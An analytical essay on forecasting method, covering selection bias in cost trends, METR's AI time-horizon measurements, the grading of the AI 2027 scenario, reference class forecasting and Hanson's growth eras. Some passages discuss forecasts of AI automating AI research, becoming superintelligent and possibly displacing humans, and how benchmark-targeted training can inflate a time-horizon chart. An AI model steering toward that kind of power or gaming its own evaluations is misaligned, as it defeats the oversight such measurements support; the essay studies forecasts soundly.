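Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen over the whole record, including nuclear power, crude oil and petrol. A forecaster at the time could not have made this selection, because it depends on later data. The hindcasts therefore tested the method only on technologies that turned out to improve, and including the other 13 might have made it look less accurate. Farmer and Lafond got similar results when they removed half the technologies at random, but they drew those halves from the 53 that remained after the selection.

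The original 66 were not a random sample either. They came mostly from published studies of falling costs, and researchers have more reason to publish a cost curve when it shows a clear decline. Lafond and colleagues, who used nearly the same data, think their sample is probably strongly biased.

Selection also affects which trends people project. *Dow 36,000*, a 1999 book, predicted that American share prices would soon soar. *Generalizing from One Trend*, an essay on an internet forum, argues that the book's two authors had mistaken recent gains for a new normal. The dot-com crash soon followed, and the Dow Jones index did not reach 36,000 until 2021. One reader of the essay replied that the number had been a reasonable guess in 1999 and that the mistake was to be confident in it. Both criticisms seem fair. Share prices had attracted attention because they had just risen so fast, and a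 forecast that allowed for accumulating shocks would have had a range wide enough to include a crash.

### The same data, continued differently

Even a long, regular series chosen without bias doesn't determine how it will continue. The philosopher Nelson Goodman made this point in the 1950s with an invented word, "grue". A thing is grue if it is green and someone examines it before a chosen future date, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. The evidence fits both generalisations perfectly, but the first emerald examined after the date will be green if all emeralds are green, and blue if all emeralds are grue.

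Goodman argued that "grue" can't be rejected just because its definition mentions a date, since which definitions need a date depends on which words one starts with. Someone who had grown up with "grue" and its opposite, "bleen", would need a date to define "green". His own solution was to trust the words that people have used successfully in past predictions. That works for emeralds, but it helps much less with a new kind of thing, because nobody has a history of successful predictions about it. Norton's demand for a supporting fact is more useful here. Chemists know that traces of chromium or vanadium make emeralds green, and nothing they know about these metals suggests that the date matters.

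Forecasters face this problem in practice when they decide which production to count. *The structure of technological learning* (Atouife and Jenkins, 2026) applied Wright's law to electrolysers, machines that use electricity to split water into hydrogen and oxygen. The world had about 24 gigawatts of capacity, nearly all of it alkaline, one of the two main types. The other is a newer type built around a membrane. If experience with either type lowers the cost of both, the next doubling requires another 24 gigawatts. If each type learns only from its own production, the membrane type starts from a much smaller base and can quickly double many times.

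Atouife and Jenkins assumed a 20% fall per doubling in both cases. With shared learning, membrane electrolysers stayed more expensive than Western-made alkaline ones throughout the projection, but with separate learning they eventually became cheaper. Both assumptions are defensible, because the two types do the same job but use different materials and have different supply chains. Atouife and Jenkins recommend running several versions and checking which conclusions hold in all of them. The error formula measures only the scatter around one chosen trend, so it leaves out the chance that the chosen trend is wrong.

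### Sudden jumps

Progress can also jump far ahead of its trend. The research group AI Impacts looked for such jumps in 37 technological trends, some of them centuries long. It found ten events that each clearly produced more progress than another century at the earlier rate would have. One was the first transatlantic telegraph, which sped up messages across the ocean. Another was a ceramic material that in 1987 raised the highest known temperature for superconductivity. The researchers chose some trends because people already suspected a jump in them, so large jumps are probably rarer than these results suggest.

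In a random walk with normally distributed shocks, such jumps should practically never occur. For solar modules, a century of progress in one year would lower the logarithm of cost by 10, more than 60 times a typical yearly shock. Farmer and Lafond checked whether extreme shocks were more common than their model implies and found little sign of it. But they studied the costs of established products, whereas several of AI Impacts' jumps came when a new technology replaced an old one.

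The first nuclear weapons were among the ten. They represented thousands of years of progress in the energy released per kilogram of explosive, but AI Impacts found no clear jump in the energy released per dollar. A forecaster in 1940 who projected the cost of explosive power might have been roughly right about 1945 without foreseeing the bomb.

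## Can a trend say when a new kind of event will arrive?

A farmer who sees the autumn air cool by two degrees a week can work out when it will reach zero, and knows from earlier winters that the pond will freeze soon afterwards. Hume's prince could have measured the same cooling on a journey north and forecast the temperature just as well, but he would not have known that water freezes at zero.

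To forecast an event from a trend, a forecaster must project a measured quantity, such as temperature, and also name the value at which the event will happen. A good record of projecting the quantity supports only the projection, not the choice of threshold. A farmer can learn the threshold for frost damage from past freezes, but an unprecedented event has no past cases to learn from.

Many forecasts about AI have this form. In March 2025, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, introduced one of their best-known indicators, the time horizon.

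### How METR measures a time horizon

An AI system's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can score them. METR pays professionals to do most of the tasks as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's length. It relies on estimates for the rest. The AI system then tries every task six times.

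METR fits a curve to the results that shows the chance of success falling as tasks get longer. If a task takes people *t* hours and the system's horizon is *h* hours, the chance is 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵇ), where *b* sets how steeply the curve falls. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half. With *b* = 1 and a horizon of five hours, the system would complete 80% of 75-minute tasks and 20% of 20-hour tasks, so its 80% horizon would be 75 minutes. Because *b* alone sets the slope, better results on the longest tasks can flatten the whole curve and lower the 80% horizon. METR (2026) acknowledges this flaw in a note on the measure's limits.

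The horizon describes how hard a task is, not how long the system works on it, since AI systems are usually several times faster than people. A system also doesn't have even odds on every task near its horizon. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours, but among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third.

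### From five hours to a month of work

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a horizon of about five hours, the longest that METR had measured by the end of that year. A month of full-time work, about 167 hours, is 33 times as long, so a month-long horizon was about five doublings away (a factor of 32). The wait is the doubling time multiplied by log₂(*T*/*h*), where *T* is the threshold and *h* is the current horizon. In METR's original trend, from 2019 to early 2025, the horizon doubled about every seven months, but the doubling time for more recent systems appeared to be four months or less.

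| Length of task | Doublings from 5 hours | Date at 7 months each | Date at 4 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| A week (40 hours) | 3.0 | August 2027 | November 2026 |
| A month (167 hours) | 5.1 | October 2028 | July 2027 |
| A year (2,000 hours) | 8.6 | December 2030 | October 2028 |
| Three years (6,000 hours) | 10.2 | November 2031 | April 2029 |

These dates count from November 2025 and leave out the usual error in a projected trend, which grows with the distance.

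METR's February 2026 estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, well above the projection at either rate. The model came out two and a half months after its predecessor, when the projection was 6.4 hours at the slower rate and 7.7 at the faster one. However, the estimate's 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so it could not rule out either rate.

METR was running out of tasks hard enough to tell strong systems apart. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers the months up to February, described the tasks as nearly saturated, and in May METR warned that readings above 16 hours were unreliable. The slower projection for November 2026 was 16 hours and the faster one was 40, so the old tasks could no longer measure the difference between them.

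That month Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's new measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). They had added much longer tasks and some more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still growing exponentially, but the systems did worse on work that called for judgement. METR asked the systems to design new tests for AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful.

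### How firm is the doubling time?

The estimated rate had already changed once without any new systems. In January 2026 METR (2026) enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228 and recalculated the doubling time. It stayed at 196 days for the whole period since 2019, but fell from 165 days to 131 for systems released since 2023 and from 109 to 89 for those released since 2024. The new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which made the line between them steeper. METR thought the new tasks probably differed slightly in difficulty from the old ones. It had also timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more.

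Some observers took the revision as evidence about AI progress. *METR Time Horizons* (2026), an essay on an internet forum, estimated recent growth at about tenfold a year, up from roughly threefold before 2024. Its author expected a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, because companies could not keep expanding reinforcement learning, one type of training, so rapidly for much longer.

Errors in the human times seem to affect the forecast only modestly. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis, allowing for failed human attempts and for tasks that few people had tried. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3, but that is only 1.2 doublings, or about five months at the faster rate. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people,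 a possible bias that remains untested.

A doubling of the time horizon may also be a bigger step at some task lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that AI systems have about as much trouble with two-minute tasks as with thirty-minute ones. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. This casts some doubt on the older part of the trend. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time, so doublings in that range are more comparable.

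### A forecast that lasted a few weeks

On 14 January 2026 the forecaster Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted the longest horizon that METR would measure by the end of the year. The long-run trend implied slightly less than 20 hours. Cotra raised this to 24 hours because growth might have sped up. The forecast gave a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40.

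Claude Opus 4.6 appeared in February, and Cotra withdrew the forecast in *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), on the blog Planned Obsolescence. She thought the 12-hour estimate was too noisy to take literally. She gave more weight to the system's results on the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, 14 of which it had solved at least some of the time. Her new guess was more than 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could still measure it.

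Cotra had also given a 10% chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2026. Other forecasters told her this was too high, but after the February result she decided it was about right. Her probability for the event was back at 10%, even though her forecast for the indicator had more than quadrupled. She explained that research also takes judgement and creativity, at which AI systems still seemed worse than people. Even someone who works on the measurements saw only a loose connection between the horizon and the event.

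### Grading AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) is a much more detailed forecast. In its scenario, AI takes over the programming at a leading company in early 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. Its many dated numbers make it unusually easy to check.

In February 2026, AI Futures Project graded its own forecasts in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, which compared the actual pace of progress with the predicted pace for each numerical prediction. Scores on a programming test called SWE-bench Verified, for example, were predicted to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025 but reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue, at about $20 billion a year, slightly beat the predicted $18 billion. Overall, progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace.

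The authors then adjusted the scenario's dates for the slower pace. In the scenario, the jump from automated programming to superintelligence takes up all of 2027, which began 21 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, those 21 months become 32, and the jump runs from late 2027 to mid-2029.

The 65% figure depends heavily on the averaging method. Seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, which was mostly on schedule, so the predictions were averaged within categories before the categories were combined. Averaging the predictions individually gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. At 84%, the jump would start around May 2027. Using categories is sensible because computing power is a poor guide to what a system can do, but someone who wanted an earlier date could have defended the other method.

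The comparison also depends on what the scenario predicted. The time horizon curve in a graph published with it contained an error. Progress was at 66% of the pace of that curve, but at 104% of the pace of the curve the authors' model should have produced. Another low score, for how much AI speeds up software research, came mostly from a new estimate of the speed-up in early 2025 and had little to do with the rate of change, as one of the authors explained in a reply on the blog Second Thoughts.

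In August 2026 the authors put the pace at 70% to 90%, and Kokotajlo used 75%. They had dropped the old predictions for mid-2025 benchmarks, including the one that was wrong about SWE-bench, so part of the improvement may come from grading a different set of predictions. They also did all the grading themselves, though they published a spreadsheet of every prediction and result.

In November they changed their minds again. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company was improving its systems about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI's help, a point reached five months earlier than in the scenario. Less than three months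 before, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of this below 4%. They now expect that during 2027 a company will be able to replace all its human researchers with AI.

METR's estimate is a weak basis for such a large revision. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' systems are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check it.

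All these grades measure how fast the indicators are moving. They cannot show whether automated programming would lead to superintelligence within a year, because nobody has automated programming to that extent yet. A scenario could be exactly on schedule until the end of 2026 and still be wrong about everything after that.

### What the benchmark leaves out

METR warns that even an eight-hour horizon would not mean that AI can do any eight-hour job. Its tasks need no background knowledge of a particular project, so the human times are closer to a new employee's than an experienced one's. Most jobs also involve working with other people and pursuing goals that a program can't score. AI systems performed substantially worse when METR had their work judged as a whole instead of by automatic tests.

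Companies have begun to publish results from their own work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports figures that accompany OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). Without human help, OpenAI's agents finish 46% of research tasks that last two to four hours, which suggests a 50% horizon of around three hours on such work. The projection from METR's five-hour figure would give between 16 and 40 hours by then.

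In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons at 80% success. Those inferred from benchmark scores were 33 times as long as the horizon in OpenAI's internal work and 41 times as long as the one in Google's. Naam concluded that forecasts based on benchmarks greatly overstate what AI can do, but also discusses the objection that some of the companies' tasks may be impossible. If more than a fifth of them were, no system could reach 80% success.

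Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* gives a much smaller gap, putting the 50% horizon on typical tasks inside AI companies at a half or a third of the one on METR's tasks. But on software tasks that are cheap and easy to check, it puts the horizon at about 20 times the one on METR's. The same systems' horizons therefore differ by a factor of 40 to 60 between these two kinds of programming. This is five or six doublings, as much as an increase from five hours to a month of work.

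Success on benchmarks may also carry over poorly to other work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six systems on tasks from Epoch AI's work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees, not even the two that ranked highest on its own index of AI abilities.

### Who chooses the threshold?

Even with a perfect benchmark, somebody has to decide what horizon corresponds to the event being forecast. The AI Futures Project forecasts the arrival of an "automated coder", defined as AI so useful that a company would sooner dismiss all its human programmers than stop using it for programming. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Kokotajlo cut the required 80% horizon from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 was so impressive. He also shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. The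 lower requirement removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at the faster rate. The two changes helped to bring the median date forward from late 2029 to mid-2028.

Changes of this size had happened before, in the other direction. FutureSearch, a forecasting group, had worked on the scenario's original dates. Its *AI 2027 Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo and Lifland pushed their median dates back by years during 2025, then moved them about a year and a half earlier in April 2026.

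The threshold could be much lower than a year. Cotra points out that people rarely do a year-long software project as one task, and instead split it into pieces that take days or weeks. If AI systems could manage the splitting, a system that reliably handled 80-hour tasks might complete projects of any size. Cotra doubts that this would fully work, because dividing up a six-month project well might itself take two months. By August the AI Futures forecasters were unsure whether any finite horizon corresponded to an automated coder. They gave more weight to estimates of how much AI speeds up programmers, where the threshold seemed clearer.

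Cotra had faced a larger version of this problem in a 2020 draft report for Open Philanthropy. The indicator was the amount of computation that a developer could afford for training one AI system, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. The event was transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Nobody knew how much computation that would take, so Cotra looked for comparisons in biology, the "biological anchors" for which the report became known.

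The lowest anchor was the computation a human brain performs between birth and adulthood, about 10²⁴ operations. The highest was the computation performed by all nervous systems in the evolutionary history that led to humans, about 10⁴¹. Most of the others started from the size of the brain and estimated how much training an artificial network of similar power would need. Cotra weighted the anchors by her own judgement, projected the indicator, and got a median of about 2050. In 2022 she moved the median to about 2040.

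The lowest and highest anchors differ by a factor of 10¹⁷, or about 56 doublings. If affordable computation doubled every year, it would reach the highest anchor about 56 years after the lowest. A 25% error in the doubling time would move a date 20 years away by only five years. Most of the uncertainty therefore came from the threshold, and decades of data on computer chip prices could not reduce that part.

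### Does a projected trend make the outcome look inevitable?

In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) object to such forecasts on historical grounds. They argue that disagreements about whether AI will transform society come less from technical knowledge than from beliefs about how history works. One of those beliefs is that technology as a whole follows a curve, whatever happens to any particular invention.

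An early example is the American historian Henry Adams, who noticed in 1904 that coal production kept doubling. Adams inferred a general law of acceleration and later extended it to thought, predicting that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. The growth in coal production was real, but it gave no reason to believe that thought would speed up in the same way. In 1983 the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge went further, arguing that people could be surer of a coming technological "singularity" than of the process that would cause it. His view implies that people's decisions along the way hardly matter.

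Fisher and Severini accept that not everyone who expects transformative AI thinks like this. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, for example, made this expectation conditional on current trends continuing and on superintelligence being possible. But Fisher and Severini suspect that the more cautious arguments often still rely on the assumption of a fixed direction.

Kokotajlo and colleagues reject the charge. They wrote two endings for *AI 2027*, one with a slowdown, and stated that the scenario was "not a recommendation or exhortation". In November 2025 they added that 2027 had been their single most likely year and that their median dates were somewhat later. Since August 2026 they have made their forecasts conditional on companies going as fast as the technology allows. Lifland and colleagues also call for a pause, which would make little sense if they thought the outcome was fixed.

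This is a good answer to the claim that they believe in inevitability. But a forecast that assumes no slowdown only estimates when the event would happen under that assumption. Estimating when it will happen also requires the probability that governments or companies will slow down, which no trend in computing power or time horizons can provide. Readers can easily miss the condition, especially when the forecast's title is a year.

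### Forecasts that change the trend

A forecast about technology, unlike a forecast of frost, can affect what it predicts, because it can change how much people invest in the technology and so how fast it improves. This is called reflexivity. From the 1990s, for example, chip makers used Moore's law to set shared targets in their industry plans. Moore's law then held partly because companies worked to keep up with it, so its success is weaker evidence than it seems that such trends continue by themselves.

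Fisher and Severini think something similar is happening with AI. A company or government that believes transformative AI is coming has a reason to develop it before its rivals do, and its spending helps bring about what it expected. In 1993, Vinge listed the desire for competitive advantage among the causes of the singularity.

A forecast can also fail because people act on it. If governments had paused AI development because of the November forecast, no company would replace its researchers in 2027. The forecast would then look wrong, even if it had been right about what would have happened without the pause. This makes it difficult to score forecasters on events they are trying to prevent.

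The indicator can be influenced in the same way. *How to game the METR plot*, another forum essay, points out that only 14 tasks covered the range of lengths that mattered most at the time, so one or two extra successes could noticeably lengthen a system's time horizon. Many of these tasks were cybersecurity puzzles or machine learning exercises, which companies were already training their systems to do. The essay does not claim that the companies were aiming at METR's chart, since they have commercial reasons to want those skills. But this kind of training can raise a system's time horizon faster than it raises the system's ability to do other work, so a threshold chosen before the training would be too low.

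## Which past cases count as similar enough?

In the 1970s, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman was on a small team designing a course on decision-making for Israeli high schools. He asked each member how long it would take to prepare a proposal for the education ministry, and the answers ranged from 18 to 30 months. Then he asked a colleague with long experience of new courses to think of similar projects. The colleague recalled that about 40% of such teams had given up and that none of the others had finished in less than seven years. He also thought that their team was below average. He had known these figures when he gave his own estimate but had not used them until Kahneman asked about similar projects. The project took eight years. Green and Armstrong (2004) retell the story in *Structured Analogies for Forecasting* to show how much a forecaster can gain from listing past cases.

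Kahneman and his collaborator Amos Tversky called this error the planning fallacy. People underestimate how long their own project will take, even when they know that similar projects ran late. In 1979 the two recommended starting from the spread of results in similar cases, an approach later called the outside view.

More detailed planning doesn't make predictions more accurate. *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter* (Yudkowsky, 2010) describes an experiment in which some people explained exactly where, when and how they would do their Christmas shopping. They expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, while people who only named a date expected to finish about four days before. Both groups finished about three days before.

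Past cases work well in planning because planners tend to err in the same direction. *The Outside View isn't magic*, an essay on an internet forum, points out that people gradually correct a model that leaves something out, but rarely lose a bias just by seeing more data. Comparing a plan with past results can correct the bias without anyone having to understand it.

### Flyvbjerg's method for large projects

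The planning researcher Bent Flyvbjerg turned the outside view into a procedure called reference class forecasting. The British government adopted it for large transport projects in 2004, and planners first used it that year to estimate the cost of a proposed tram line in Edinburgh. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2013) divides it into three steps. The planners choose a class of comparable completed projects. They work out how far each one went over budget and arrange the overruns from smallest to largest. Then they find their own project's place in this distribution and adjust the budget to match. According to *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013), the hardest part is finding good comparison projects with valid data.

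Suppose that planners expect a project to cost £200 million. In one of the British reference classes, 40% of projects overran by at most 10%, and 80% by at most 32%. Planners can use these figures to set a budget without knowing what will go wrong. If they will accept a 20% risk of going over budget, they should add 32% and ask for £264 million. If they will accept a 60% risk, they need to add only 10%, which makes £220 million.

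The method seems to work. *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment*, a study of 107 major projects, found that the average overrun fell from 38% to 5% after planners began to use it. Some of this improvement is automatic, since raising every budget reduces overruns. A lower average doesn't show that planners became better at telling which projects would go wrong, but a government estimating the cost of its whole programme mainly needs the average to be right. The method also corrects for dishonesty. *Updating the evidence behind the optimism bias uplifts for transport appraisals*, a British government report, lists deliberate misrepresentation as a possible cause of low estimates, alongside optimism and the economic incentives to get projects approved.

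A city that has never had a subway can use this method for its first one, because many other cities have dug tunnels and laid tracks with the same technology. *Survival of the Unfittest* (2013) argues that large infrastructure projects benefit especially from the outside view for this reason. It also concedes that the method may miss outcomes more extreme than any in the record, and that a good reference class is harder to find for a new and unfamiliar technology.

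### Every case belongs to many classes

The Victorian logician John Venn noticed that anything has countless properties and so belongs to countless classes. Suppose an insurer wants to know the chance that a 60-year-old woman will die within ten years. It is 6% among all women her age, 13% among those who smoke, and 2% among those who run marathons. She smokes and runs marathons. All three percentages may be correct, but the insurer needs one number. Philosophers call this the reference class problem.

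The philosopher of science Hans Reichenbach recommended using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. For an insurer assessing a 60-year-old woman who smokes and runs marathons, this rules out the class of all 60-year-old women, but it doesn't help the insurer choose between smokers and runners. Marathon runners who smoke would be a better class than either, but there might be only five of them. Narrower classes usually resemble the new case more closely but contain fewer cases to learn from.

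Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that versions of the reference class problem affect all the main interpretations of probability, including the view that probabilities are degrees of belief. Many philosophers have treated it as a problem only for people who define probability as a frequency, but someone whose beliefs should follow the evidence also has to decide which frequencies to follow.

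An insurer with a million customers can test different ways of classifying them and keep the one that gives the smallest errors. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* argues that making many predictions at once reduces the problem in this way, but that statistics alone cannot solve it for an individual case. An unprecedented event is an individual case, with no large set of similar predictions to test classifications against.

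### Four classes for advanced AI

Forecasters have compared advanced AI with very different sets of past events:

| Reference class | What happened in past cases | What this suggests about advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| New technologies | Living standards rose, but no single technology visibly changed the growth rate of the world economy between 1950 and 2003 | Large benefits at a familiar pace |
| Predictions of a new world, good or bad | The predictions failed | People can ignore the forecast |
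| Arrivals of a more capable species | Some older species declined or died out | Humans could lose their dominant position |
| Accelerations of economic growth | Growth became 60 to 250 times as fast | The economy could double in weeks or months |

The figures in the first and last rows come from the economist Robin Hanson's *Economics Of The Singularity*, in IEEE Spectrum. Yudkowsky quotes a forum user called taw, who proposed the second class and gave it a success rate of 0%. Even if that is right, the rule of succession would give the next such prediction about a 1% chance after 100 failures. More seriously, the class groups predictions by what people expected and ignores their reasons, so anyone who relied on it in 1939 would have dismissed warnings about atomic bombs along with cult prophecies.

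A forecast that compares AI to a newly arrived species depends on which cases the forecaster counts. Modern humans spread and Neanderthals disappeared, but most species that people carry to a new region never become established there. A list of famous displacements leaves out those failures. AI also differs from earlier newcomers because it is designed by the species it might displace, which could make it either safer or more dangerous than the comparison suggests.

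New technologies are the largest reference class and the only one with enough cases to estimate a useful base rate, but the dispute is over whether AI belongs in it. Hanson thinks ordinary inventions don't change the growth rate because each improves only a small part of the economy, whereas machines that could replace human labour would affect nearly all of it.

### Hanson's growth eras

The most detailed attempt to build a reference class for such a change is Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), which divides two million years of history into eras of steady growth. It uses 54 estimates of total world output, most of which economists had inferred from population. Its account of the period before 10,000 BC rests on only two population estimates.

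Hanson modelled output as a sum of exponential curves. In this model a faster kind of growth starts out too small to notice, and the whole economy speeds up once it outgrows the older kind. The best fit had four curves, and he added the growth of animal brains as a possible earlier era:

| What was growing | When it became dominant | Doubling time | Doublings while dominant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest animal brains | 550 million BC | 34 million years | About 16 |
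| Hunting economy | 2 million BC | 230,000 years | 8.7 |
| Farming economy | 4700 BC | 860 years | 7.5 |
| Early industry | 1730 | 58 years | 3.2 |
| Industry | 1903 | 15 years | More than 6.3 by 2000 |

He suspected that early industry was not a real era and that it appeared in the model only because the change from farming to industry was so gradual. He therefore preferred a version with just three economic eras, in which some transitions could be slower than others. In that version, industry has an underlying doubling time of 6.3 years, which the world economy has not reached because the transition is still under way.

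Hanson assumed that the next era would differ from industry about as much as earlier eras had differed from one another. In his preferred version, growth sped up by a factor of roughly 150 to 240 at each transition. Dividing industry's doubling time of 6.3 years by these factors gives a new doubling time of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. To estimate when the next era would begin, he assumed that industry would last for as many doublings as an earlier era. The estimate was 1976 based on hunting and 1996 based on farming, both of which had already passed, and 2072 based on brain growth. A different way of counting doublings gave dates between 2067 and 2120.

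In the May 2000 version of the paper, Hanson found it "hard to escape the conclusion" that a dramatic change was likely within a century. In the abstract of the final version, he wrote more cautiously that the pattern "weakly suggests" such a change.

The caution is justified, because the forecast depends heavily on a modelling choice. The version with four curves fits history almost as well, but it gives doubling times from under three weeks to four years. Hanson's magazine article has a similar problem. He predicts that growth would speed up 60 to 250 times and the economy would then double every week to every month. But if the present doubling time is 15 years, that speed-up gives three weeks to three months. His shorter figures seem to rely on the 6.3-year doubling time estimated in his preferred version.

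Hanson also ran a hindcast using only the data up to 1900. The version with four curves predicted that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, and it actually grew 37-fold. His preferred version predicted only 22-fold growth, mainly because it placed the end of the shift to industry 40 years later. These are good results for a century-long forecast, but industry was well under way by 1900, so they don't test whether the method can predict a new era.

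A harder test is to apply the method to farming from the viewpoint of someone in 1700. Hunting had lasted for 8.7 of its own, slower doublings. If farming, which doubled every 860 years, had lasted for as many doublings, industry would have taken over around 2780. In this version of the model, it took over in 1730, about a thousand years earlier. Hanson concluded that the method is less reliable for dates than for growth rates.

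### Another curve through the same history

Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, also took an outside view of economic history, but without dividing it into eras. In this model the growth rate rises steadily as the economy gets larger, because a larger economy can support more innovation. Roodman estimated that each doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 46%, so each doubling takes about two-thirds as long as the one before. If the first takes 20 years, the second takes 14 and the third takes 9. Infinitely many such doublings would fit into about 63 years, so output would be infinite by then.

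Roodman's model, which allowed for random shocks, gave a median date of 2047 for this explosion. Infinite output is physically impossible, and Roodman took the result only as a sign that the world economy may be less stable than it looks. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues used an earlier model of this kind to calculate that the human population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. The population in 2026 is a little over eight billion.

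Hanson's and Roodman's models both draw on the historical record, but Hanson's predicts a jump to a new steady growth rate, while Roodman's predicts continuous acceleration. A forecaster who looked only at the last two centuries of that record, when income per person in the United States grew by a steady 1.7% or so a year, could expect no dramatic change. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* found it unclear whether forecasters should focus on the very long record of acceleration or the recent record of stagnation. The data cannot settle this, because forecasters disagree about which part of the data resembles the future.

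### Would the pattern have held in a different history?

Armstrong and colleagues proposed testing patterns that have no known cause with what they call a counterfactual resiliency check. The forecaster imagines that history had gone slightly differently and asks whether the pattern would still have appeared. If not, there is less reason to expect the pattern to continue.

Armstrong and his co-authors thought that Hanson's eras of hunting, farming and industry held up badly when they imagined history going differently. Climate or geography could have confined early humans to a few regions and delayed both hunting and farming. Industry might have started with the ancient Greeks, though probably more slowly, or much later if Europe had lacked large coal reserves. Moore's law held up better. As long as modern civilisation survived, they could find few plausible ways to break it, except perhaps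 by removing the free market. People who cite Moore's law seldom mention that it may depend on a free market.

Hanson offers a partial answer by suggesting that a new kind of growth may become possible only when the economy reaches a certain size. A plague that set farming back by 500 years would then delay industry by about as long, without changing how many times the economy doubled during the farming era. But this doesn't resolve the case of the Greeks, because if industry had taken over in 300 BC, farming would have lasted for about five doublings instead of 7.5, and the forecast for the next era would be different.

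Nobody can check what would have happened in ancient Greece, so the test only compares one set of beliefs about history with another. Armstrong and his co-authors accept this and say that its purpose is to show where people disagree. The test is still useful for comparing classes. If three of 100 road projects had gone differently, the distribution of overruns would hardly change, but Hanson has only two or three transitions, so one accident of history could have changed the whole pattern.

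### How far does the outside view reach?

Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, disagreed with Hanson about this for years. In his essay, he compares reference class forecasting to drawing balls from a barrel. If 157 students have each handed in homework about a day before the deadline, the next student probably will too, whatever that student plans. The new case resembles the past cases as much as they resemble one another, and similar causes affect all of them, so a forecaster can reasonably rely on the past cases and ignore the student's reasons for optimism.

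Yudkowsky argues that self-improving AI is not similar enough to the invention of farming for the outside view to be reliable. The homework experiments support using the outside view for homework, but they don't show that a forecaster who has extrapolated from farming and industry should ignore arguments about how AI works. Yudkowsky calls disputes over which past cases to use "reference class tennis", because each side picks the class that supports what it already believes. He writes that he could do the same by grouping AI with the origin of life and the appearance of human designers, which would make any forecast of business as usual look absurdly timid. He would rather reason about causes, even if this yields only vague predictions. In the comments on *The Weak Inside View*, an earlier essay, he admits that he cannot produce a date this way.

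Hanson replied that he had never tried to end the discussion and had spent a lot of time on Yudkowsky's arguments. He thought every forecast relies on abstractions, and the important question is how well grounded they are. An outside view uses surface features already known to be informative, whereas an inside view uses deeper concepts and longer chains of inference. Hanson wanted Yudkowsky to explain what concepts such as "intelligence" and "self-improving" leave out, and how well others had done when they relied on them. Yudkowsky answered that a forecaster should list the underlying events without their labels and see how much they reveal about the new case. He thought farming would then reveal very little about AI.

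Yudkowsky is right that evidence from repeated tasks does not automatically support comparisons across two million years. His objection also applies to many people who invoke the outside view without statistics. But it does not make his own method more reliable. Hanson's question about track records is fair, because a theory of self-improving AI had no record of success in 2010. A weak comparison can still be the best evidence available if the alternative is an untested theory.

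Kokotajlo's *Taboo “Outside View”* (2021) lists things that people had called the outside view, including trend extrapolation, deference to experts, averages of several methods, and the feeling that an idea sounds too much like science fiction. One well-known forecast of AI timelines appears on both this list and his list of things called the inside view. He guessed that only about 20% of uses of "outside view" involved a reference class, and complained that the other methods benefited from the good reputation of reference classes. He proposed dropping the term and naming the actual method. He also distinguished reference classes from analogies, which use fewer cases and looser similarities, as when AI is compared with a new species.

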